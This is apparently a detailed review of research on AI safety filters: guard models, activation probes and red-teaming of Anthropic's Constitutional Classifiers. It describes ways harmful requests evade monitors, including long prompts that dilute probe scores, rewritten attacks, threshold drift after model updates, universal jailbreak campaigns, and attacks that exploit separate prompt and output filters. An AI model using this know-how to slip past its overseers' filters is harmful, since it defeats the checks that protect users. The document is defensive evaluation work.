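The guards may vary so much because each one has to learn too many rules, as Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. An AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks a rule about agents, but the deletion may not fit any ordinary definition of harmful content or a cyberattack. The paper claims that training one model on such different rules blurs the boundaries between them.

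To test this, they built GuardZoo, a set of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, relabelled under 15 categories of harm. They describe it as human-annotated, but people decided only 12,327 of the labels. Three language models set the other 20,133 by unanimous agreement. About 35% of the unsafe conversations belong to more than one category.

The proposed system, RouteGuard, has five small expert guards, each trained on one group of harms. A router sends each conversation to the relevant experts, or to none if the conversation looks safe. The system flags the conversation if any of these experts finds a violation.

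Specialisation helped most clearly in the agent-safety category, where a specialised guard with 0.6 billion parameters had an F1 of 94.4, compared with 80.6 for a single guard of the same size trained on everything. It also helped with cyberattacks and physical harm. But with larger models, the single guard did better than the specialist on social harms such as hate speech, so training on many rules together apparently helps in some cases.

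Mo and colleagues tested the guards outside the training domain by fine-tuning them all on seven of the nine sources and holding out the other two. The last column shows how well each system identified the categories of harm in unsafe conversations.

| System | Unsafe F1, training sources | Unsafe F1, held-out sources | Category F1, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 91.4 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
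| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 46.4 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.5 | 66.3 | 53.0 |

RouteGuard's router and experts are all versions of Qwen3Guard, and routing among them worked much better than using a single Qwen3Guard. But a single Llama Guard was almost as good as RouteGuard at separating safe conversations from unsafe ones. RouteGuard's advantage was in identifying the type of harm, which helps people reviewing the flags but doesn't stop any more harmful text.

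The drop in F1 on the held-out sources exaggerates how much worse the guards performed there. Judging from the published figures, nearly 60% of the conversations from the training sources are unsafe, compared with 15–24% of those from the held-out ones. F1 falls when harm is rarer, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. But Qwen3Guard-8B's recall also fell, from at least 84% to at most about 35%. All the labels came from one procedure, so a change of policy is a less likely explanation for this fall than it was for Young's prompts.

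The held-out conversations come from new sources but mostly involve familiar harms. To cover a harm that none of the experts learned, someone would still have to collect examples and train another expert.

### What a pooled score hides

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) combined four public datasets into a benchmark of 79,331 prompts and ranked 14 open guards by recall. Qwen3Guard-4B came first with 84.0%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard came 13th with 24.9%.

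The ranking by Harsh and colleagues compares guards with very different false-positive rates. The published precision and recall imply that Qwen3Guard flagged about 46% of the safe prompts and gpt-oss-safeguard about 7%. Qwen3Guard has three possible verdicts (safe, unsafe and controversial), and the ranking counts "controversial" as unsafe. When Harsh and colleagues counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall fell to 46.8%, which would put it 10th, and its false-positive rate fell to about 7%. At that similar false-positive rate, it still caught far more than gpt-oss-safeguard. Qwen3Guard was therefore the better of the two on this benchmark, but by less than the ranking suggests.

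RealToxicityPrompts supplies 85% of the prompts, including all of the safe ones. An automatic toxicity scorer labelled these prompts, so the guards' scores largely measure agreement with another classifier. The labels depend on the average score of the prompt and a continuation, but the guards receive only the prompt, so a guard could be marked wrong for missing toxicity in the continuation.

Small groups of prompts barely affect a guard's overall recall. Qwen3Guard caught only 54.5% of the prompts from StrongREJECT, a dataset of forbidden requests, while the next four guards in the ranking caught all of them. But these prompts make up only 154 of the benchmark's 43,393 unsafe prompts, so Qwen3Guard's 70 misses lowered its overall recall by less than 0.2 percentage points. Only 173 of the unsafe prompts concern suicide and self-harm, so a guard that missed all of them would lose 0.4 points.

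Guards with similar overall recall can also fail on different harms. EthicalEye caught 60.3% of harmful content overall and DuoGuard caught 63.6%, but EthicalEye caught 92.3% of profanity and 18.6% of violence, while DuoGuard caught 76.6% and 84.1%. EthicalEye would be a poor choice for a service that mainly needs to catch violence. Yet it caught 44.2% of threats, which the benchmark counts separately, while DuoGuard caught 23.8%. Both this study and GuardSet-X found that no guard was best at everything.

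Comparing guards at the same false-positive rate removes differences in operating point, but their scores still vary widely between types of test. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) allowed guards to flag up to 10% of harmless cases. Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of harmful cases in a test of tasks split into smaller steps and 49% in a test of injected instructions. Qwen3Guard caught 69% and 24%. Llama Guard 4 did better on both tests, although it ranked two places from the bottom in Harsh and colleagues' comparison, far below Qwen3Guard.

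Young tested only prompts, as did Harsh and colleagues, so their miss rates don't transfer directly to output filters. Oblakov and colleagues tested both prompts and responses in Russian. All 15 guards in their main comparison missed a larger share of harmful responses than of harmful prompts that weren't disguised. Qwen3Guard-8B, for example, missed 26% of the responses and 8% of the prompts. However, the guards received each response without its prompt, as if a user had written it, so the gap might be smaller in normal use. The test also included only about 60 harmful responses.

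### Whether larger guards generalise better

Young's suggestion that smaller guards may generalise better is based on two unconvincing comparisons. ShieldGemma-2B was 7.7 points more accurate than the 9B version, but its accuracy varied by 20.7 points when Young changed the template for its instructions. LlamaGuard-3-1B was more accurate than the 8B version and caught more harmful prompts, but it also misclassified 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the 8B version. On GuardSet-X, the larger ShieldGemma had the higher F1 in all 12 areas.

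Harsh and colleagues conclude that larger guards are not safer. Across the 14 guards they tested, the correlation between recall and the logarithm of model size was 0.21, too weak to distinguish from chance. But these guards also differ in training data, policy and threshold, any of which could mask an effect of size. The underlying model matters too. Wu and colleagues found that guards built on Qwen models generally detected more unsafe content than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma.

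Comparisons within one family of guards avoid most of these problems. Oblakov and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3Guard, with these F1 scores.

| Size | English prompts (Aegis 2.0) | Russian prompts | Russian responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 4B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 8B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Model size made almost no difference on a standard English benchmark but a large difference in Russian. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found a similar tendency with translated user requests to AI agents. Every significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In guards with 12 billion or more, the significant changes were all in false positives. Larger models probably process unfamiliar languages better, which would help them recognise familiar harms in those languages.

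Size seems to help less when a guard faces a kind of task or source that it wasn't trained on. *UniGuard* (2026) tested guards of three sizes on input formats and policies absent from their training. The 4-billion-parameter version was only slightly better than the 0.6-billion one, and the 8-billion version wasn't consistently better than the 4-billion one. On GuardZoo's held-out sources, the fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B did worse than the 4B version. MOOD's larger guards caught more unseen failures on average, but only modestly.

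## What happens to a filter that reads activations when the model or its inputs change?

The guard models in the previous section read text, so they give any particular exchange the same score after an operator updates the chatbot. The update affects them only by changing what the chatbot writes. An activation probe reads the numbers that the chatbot computes while processing the text. Retraining the chatbot changes those numbers, so an unchanged probe can score the same text differently. New kinds of input can also affect the probe.

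### How a probe turns activations into a score

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers. To build a probe, a developer picks a layer, runs labelled examples through the model and trains a small classifier on the hidden states. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum,

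score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where x is the hidden state averaged over the tokens, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The system flags the text if the score reaches a threshold T.

The size of a change inside the model is a poor guide to the change in the filter's score. Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, with w = (3, 4) and b = 0. A prompt at x = (1, 1) scores 7. If an update moves the prompt to (5, −2), a distance of 5, it still scores 7 because it moved at right angles to w. If the update instead moves it to (1.6, 1.8), a distance of only 1, the score rises to 12.

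Developers accept this risk partly because probes require so little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, report that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Activations may also contain information that the text lacks, so a probe could in principle distinguish a deliberate deception from an honest mistake with the same wording.

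### Long prompts in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, because the activations from prompts of up to a million tokens wouldn't fit in their chips' memory. They then tested the probes on very long prompts that contained a harmful request and large amounts of ordinary code.

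| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling means (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is 0.2, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost −1, and the probe misses the request.

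An attention probe learns which tokens matter and gives them more weight, but the weights must add up to 1. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, 100 harmful tokens would get only a tenth of the total weight even if each got 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one.

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design replaces the average with a maximum. Each of several scoring units, called heads, takes the highest score it gives any token, and the probe adds up those scores. Extra code can't dilute a maximum, but it gives harmless tokens more chances to score high. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82.1% of the harmless long prompts.

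For further experiments, the team chose a compromise, a probe that computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. A single odd token therefore counts for less, and distant code doesn't count. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their results, to try about 2,500 designs. The search produced a design similar to MultiMax, though the team hadn't supplied that idea.

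The last row of the table shows that the ordinary attention probe handled long prompts once its training data included some. This raised the cost of training 22-fold, and the better designs did nearly as well without training on long prompts. A developer could therefore fix this failure by changing either the data or the design, but would first have to know that long prompts were a problem.

### Other new inputs

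Kramár and colleagues also tested conversations that turn malicious over several turns, a collection of known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten to look less like attacks. For comparison, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the same prompts. The figures are miss rates.

| Test set | In the probes' training data? | Linear probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
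|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long attacks | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten attacks | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Whether the training data included a type of attack made surprisingly little difference to the selected probe. The probe missed a quarter of the attacks that took place over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. It missed only 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, which its training data did not include. Rewritten attacks were hard for every classifier with a tolerable false-positive rate.

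Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and training data from diverse sources. Their main results measure the effect of training data only for long prompts, where changing the data cut the attention probe's miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%. The effect of design is easier to see because most of the probes trained on the same data. But a probe can also achieve a low miss rate by flagging too much. One linear probe that used a moving average missed only 5.4% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 11.5% for the selected probe.

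*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports larger losses on unfamiliar data, even though the model hadn't changed. Probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points, which the paper attributes to superficial patterns in the prompts.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe requests use the same alarming words as unsafe ones. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. At a different threshold, their default, the probes flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. The probes apparently detected the appearance of harm as well as actual harm.

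### Pairing a probe with a language model

Kramár and colleagues reduced errors further by combining the probe with prompted Gemini. The system allows prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to Gemini.

When the selected probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. A pair that sent fewer prompts to Flash still did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

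Two filters work best together when they make different mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers.

Google has used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. The study focuses on a single kind of misuse and covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how well probes would detect harmful responses.

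### A frozen probe on an updated model

In the Gemini study, only the inputs changed, but developers also update models frequently. They may fine-tune a model for a new purpose or quantize it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether probes trained on the original model still work after the model is updated. The four tasks were detecting harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained the probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, froze the probes, and measured their AUROC under 12 kinds of update at six layers. With five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

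Quantization did little damage to the probes. AUROC fell by at least 0.05, which Duan counts as a big drop, in only 1.9% of comparisons. The share was 43% after fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the weights, and 54% when a quantized model was fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, almost one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable.

The damage also depended on the task. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a big drop in 57% of comparisons, while probes for requests that a model should refuse had one in only 8%. Duan suggests that because personal information is a fine detail of the text, detecting it may depend on directions in the hidden state that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Some of the updates also trained the models to handle personal information differently, which probably added to the damage.

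The most relevant result for output filters comes from a small side experiment with 12 comparisons, in which AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read responses and by 0.030 for probes that read prompts. Twelve comparisons are too few to establish a general difference, but they give no reason to expect that model updates degrade response probes less than prompt probes.

The information a probe needs usually remains in the model's activations after an update. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Fine-tuning had mostly moved the distinction between the classes to a different direction, which the old probes' weights no longer matched.

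Tsatsos found much less damage, even from heavy retraining. He applied probes from four base models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to the chat versions of those models and to reasoning models made by fine-tuning them on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where movement doesn't change the probe's score, as in the two-number example.

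The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. Tsatsos used the layer that best separated the classes in the base model, while Duan combined results from six layers. In *NeuroFilter* (2026), probes trained on Qwen2.5 7B and applied to its instruction-tuned version lost accuracy at most layers but kept it at several later ones. The paper recommends retraining probes after every fine-tuning, since retraining takes so little compute.

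A developer can also design a probe to depend less on the exact coordinates of the model's activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100, after Qwen2.5 3B was fine-tuned. Probes that used each prompt's position relative to a set of reference points lost substantially less.

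### The same ranking with different error rates

All these comparisons use AUROC or accuracy. A deployed filter has a fixed threshold, and an update can move scores across it without changing their order. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, therefore froze the threshold along with the probe. They set it to flag 1% of harmless prompts, replaced the model with a later public version, and measured the error rates again. They tested 16 updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them also on a second dataset, for 18 test cases in total.

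Replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version produced the largest change, raising the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless prompts a day would block about 151,000 of them instead of 10,000. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. This drop of 0.0058 was the largest AUROC change in any of the 18 cases, and every probe was still fine by Duan's criteria.

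In ten of the 18 cases, the false-positive rate at least doubled, but the probes also caught more harmful prompts than before. In the Mistral case, recall rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. In seven other cases, the false-positive rate stayed between half and double its old value.

Only one update made a probe clearly more permissive. When Shire and Kim moved from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, the probe's false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous value, and its recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator who watched only for complaints about blocked prompts would have thought the filter had improved. AUROC was also little help in detecting the lost recall, because it fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

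The ten-to-one ratio is not a reliable forecast, because eight of the ten over-blocking cases came from one group of nine. In that group, every update started from a base model, and the probe read the prompt without the usual chat formatting. The other nine cases mostly involved updates from one chat model to another, with the formatting in place. Among these, two probes over-blocked and one became permissive.

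The outcome also depended on how the probe read the prompt. In the second group, Shire and Kim repeated the test using the hidden state at the last position instead of an average over the user's message, and chose the layer again. In this version, two further updates made the probe more permissive, and none made it over-block. Shire and Kim say they can't tell from the single permissive case in their main results whether such failures are common or rare.

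### How a shift in scores changes the error rates

A simple example shows how AUROC can stay the same while the error rates change. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of about 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts.

To calculate AUROC, take a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one and subtract the harmless score from the harmful score. The difference has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the probability that it is positive is

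AUROC = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92,

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the amount cancels in the subtraction and AUROC doesn't change. The threshold stays where it was, however, so more or fewer prompts now reach it.

| | Before the update | Every score rises by 1.3 | Every score falls by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 15% | 0.24% |
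| Recall | 37% | 83% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The false-positive rate changes so much because the threshold is far out in the tail of the harmless scores, where a small shift multiplies the number of harmless prompts that score above it. The column for a rise of 1.3 is close to what happened with Mistral 7B.

An update can also change how widely the scores spread. If the harmless scores kept their mean of 0 but their standard deviation grew from 1 to 1.3, the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 3.7%. Shire and Kim tested whether the mean and standard deviation are enough to explain the real changes. They took each harmless prompt's old score s and calculated

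new score = μ₁ + (s − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the old mean and standard deviation and μ₁ and σ₁ the new ones. In the second group of updates, they made 63 such comparisons across several layers. The formula gave the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of them, compared with 73% for a formula that used only the change in the mean. Among the 22 comparisons in which the rate had moved noticeably, the full formula was that close in 17. It uses scores from the updated model, so it explains a change after the fact and can't predict one.

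The purpose of an update may also matter. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B on a general set of instructions and on two datasets for safety training. The safety datasets moved the false-positive rate much further from its target than the general instructions did. At the worst layer, the rate was 21 times its target after 25 training steps on one safety dataset, compared with 1.6 times for the general instructions.

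Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful, but haven't shown that this is the cause. They trained only once on each dataset, and more training steps didn't do more damage. If the pattern holds, a developer who makes a model safer would have particular reason to retest its probe.

### Checking and re-setting the threshold

An operator can detect many of these changes without labelling anything new. All it takes is the set of harmless prompts that originally determined the threshold. The operator runs them through the updated model, calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed:

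estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

In the example where every score rises by 1.3, the ratio is about 15. Shire and Kim's check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

They tested the estimate on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group. It flagged 91.8% of the cases where the true rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the cases with such a change. A general statistical test for any change in the scores flagged 96.6% of these cases but cleared only 54.3% of the others, because scores can change without affecting the error rate. Counting how many stored prompts reached the threshold worked about as well as the estimate.

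If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can reset the threshold using the same prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the operator sets it so that about ten score at or above it. In all nine cases of the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 98% and 102% of its target without changing the probe's weights.

The stored prompts have to resemble the traffic the filter processes. Shire and Kim cite concurrent research in which resetting the threshold with prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. They also tried a repair that Duan recommends, which maps the new activations back towards the old ones and keeps the old probe. In Duan's tests, it repaired all 111 damaged cases, as measured by AUROC. In Shire and Kim's tests, one form of the mapping left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 every time, and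 another form did so in 13 of 27 cases. An operator who uses such a mapping still has to check the threshold.

Choosing a new threshold doesn't necessarily restore recall. After the Mistral 7B update, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update. On the second dataset, recall was 62.6%, down from 71.3%. In the other seven cases, recall stayed close to its old value or rose.

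Duan's results also suggest that recall can fall even when the false-positive rate is restored to 1%. At that rate, the high-stakes probes lost a median of about 12 percentage points of recall, although their median AUROC fell by only 0.014. The recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to only one or two false positives.

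A check that uses only harmless prompts can't detect such a loss. In the worked example, suppose an update raises the harmless scores by 1.3 and the operator raises the threshold by the same amount. Recall returns to 37% if the harmful scores also rose by 1.3, but is 20% if they rose by only 0.8. The stored harmless prompts get the same scores in both cases, so the check result and the new threshold are the same.

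To tell the two cases apart, the operator has to run labelled harmful prompts through the updated model. An operator who kept the harmful examples from the probe's training or testing can do this easily, and can also train a new probe on them. But those examples measure recall only on the kinds of harm they contain, so they can't show whether the probe catches any new failure that came with the update.

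## What can red-teaming show about a filter's coverage?

A stored set of harmful examples can test a filter only on the kinds of harm in the set. To test it on other kinds, developers use red teams, which try to make the filter fail. If a red team gets a harmful response past the filter, the filter has a gap, but a search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret.

### What a clean test establishes

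Suppose a developer gives a filter n harmful responses and it flags them all. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. It is 0.3% after 1,000 responses without a miss and 0.03% after 10,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same bound to public safety tests. A model that produces nothing harmful on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, could still fail on up to 0.57% of such requests, or about one in 174.

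The bound holds only for the population that the developer sampled. A filter might flag every threat but miss every false report about what a tool did. Testing it on 10,000 threats gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its miss rate, which is correct for threats. But if the chatbot seldom threatens anyone and often misreports what its tools did, the filter will miss most of the harm. Kaur points out that, without an assumption linking the test population to real use, a test with no misses puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

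The trials also have to be independent, but test prompts often come in families with similar wording. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 1,000 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 294 independent prompts. The bound then rises from 0.3% to about 1%, although this correction is approximate.

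### Estimating the share of new kinds

Most red teams do find failures, and their records contain some information about the kinds they haven't found. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the kinds that appear exactly once:

share of further failures that are of a new kind ≈ N₁/N,

where N is the number of recorded failures and N₁ is the number of kinds recorded once. If a red team records 1,000 failures and 40 of them are the only example of their kind, about 4% of further failures found the same way should be of a new kind.

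Of the 1,000 failures in the record, 40 are of a kind that appears only once. Each of those 40 would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999. A failure picked at random from the record has a 4% chance of being one of them, and the next failure has about the same chance of being new.

The estimated 4% is a share of failures, so it could consist of one new kind or 200 rare ones, and those failures could be trivial or very dangerous. The estimate also depends on how finely the red team divides failures into kinds. If the team counts the same failure in two languages as two kinds, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. A team that kept finding the same five kinds would get an estimate of zero, even if another team with different habits could easily find a sixth.

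### Why a searching attacker breaks both estimates

Both formulas assume that future failures will arise in the same way as those in the test. An attacker who searches for weaknesses violates that assumption. Suppose one in ten million ordinary prompts leads to a harmful response that the filter passes. A test with 10,000 random prompts would find no failure 99.9% of the time. The test's upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate would still hold for random prompts, but an attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it with a 100% success rate and share it with others.

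The Good-Turing estimate has the same problem. Once a developer fixes the recorded kinds of failure, attackers have a reason to look for others, so new kinds can make up far more than 4% of the failures they find.

Red teams can imitate attackers by searching too, but then each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones, so the attempts aren't independent. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if the expert running it tries 100 prompts. If 20 experts each run a separate campaign and all of them fail, the upper bound on the chance that another such campaign succeeds is about 14%.

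### A filter trained on a written constitution

The strongest evidence that a filter can catch more than close copies of its training examples is Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025. If a filter caught only close copies, people paid to search for weaknesses should get past it easily.

These filters' training examples are generated from a constitution, which is a list of permitted and forbidden content. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are permitted but recipes for mustard gas are forbidden. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless responses to them. Anthropic then translates and rewords these examples, puts some in the style of known jailbreaks, and has a model invent further attacks. The resulting data is far more varied than people could write by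 hand, but its harmful examples all belong to categories that somebody wrote down. Anthropic used this data to train one filter for prompts and another for responses.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across most harmful requests. About 183 people actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is the conservative, low end of that range.

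A language model graded each answer by comparing it with answers from a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail, and a universal jailbreak had to succeed on all ten questions. None of the 113 reports met this standard. One had appeared to, but the filter had correctly flagged the response, and an error in the surrounding software had let the system release up to 128 more tokens.

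The software developer Willison (2025) was disappointed by this definition of success, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals gaps. If partial jailbreaks count, the prototype did less well. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions in at least half the detail, and more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest question. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even across several reports. They also think many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because the grading rewarded long answers full of loosely related material.

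Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because an amateur weapon-maker would need many correct answers in a row. In their simplified model, each step of a project succeeds 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. They assume that an attacker as good as their best participant gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the rest. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. A 30-step project would succeed about 0.04% of the time (0.77³⁰), compared with 21% with an unprotected model (0.95³⁰).

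Real attackers can ask follow-up questions and retry failed steps, so the true benefit is probably smaller. The reasoning also doesn't apply to harms that take only one response, such as a chatbot telling someone that a dangerous dose is safe.

The prototype was robust, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to deploy it at that threshold. The red-teaming result therefore doesn't show how well the same filters would have done at a usable threshold.

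### New jailbreaks, familiar answers

Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version that covers only chemical weapons. They added many more categories of harmless content to the constitution and reset the thresholds. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. It required 23.7% more computation.

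Sharma and colleagues tested this version with automated attacks, including 5,681 that used methods Anthropic had kept out of the training data. The protected system blocked over 95% of these held-out attacks, while Claude alone blocked 14%. The researchers had chosen the thresholds partly for their performance on a collection of jailbreak attempts, which may have inflated the result slightly but can't explain such a large difference.

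This was hardly a test of the output filter on unfamiliar material, though, because a strange new prompt can lead to an ordinary harmful answer, and the filter had trained on answers of that kind. It did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues explain that the held-out set was not clearly outside the output filter's training distribution. They also suspect that some of the new jailbreaks made the model write worse answers, which the filter was more likely to flag.

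Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of prompts from the human red-teaming to measure how much each filter adds. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2% with the prompt filter added, and 0.5% with both filters. The output filter therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the safety training and the prompt filter.

### The public test of February 2025

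From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people took part and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline.

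This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the system and the questions had changed. Even without those changes, one success would not have been surprising. If each of the 183 active participants in the first test counts as one failed campaign, the upper bound on a similar person's chance of success is about 1.6%. One universal jailbreak among 339 people is a rate of 0.3%, well below that bound. The calculation is rough, since the participants differed greatly in skill and effort, but it shows that a test with no successes provides little assurance about a service with many attackers. At a success rate of 1.6%, 1,000 attackers would find about 16 universal jailbreaks, and even one would let other attackers through if its finder shared it.

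Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, something an attacker without expertise couldn't judge. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and update the filters. But real attackers can take longer than a week, and they have no reason to report what they find.

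### Reading the prompt and the response together

Further testing revealed attacks that exploited the division of work between the two filters. The output filter read only the response, but whether a response is harmful can depend on the prompt. "Yes, that dose is fine" is good advice to someone who asked about one tablet but could kill someone who asked about 50. A filter that reads only those words has to give them the same score in both cases.

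In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues closed this gap with the exchange filter described earlier. It is the existing type of prompt filter, applied to the prompt and response together without special training for the task. The extra information probably explains much of the improvement, though some may come from the new filter being larger than the old output filter.

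The next design reduces computation by putting a smaller filter in front, which passes only suspicious exchanges to the large one. The final system replaces the smaller filter with the activation probe described earlier. The table below compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

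| System | Attempts by red teams | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

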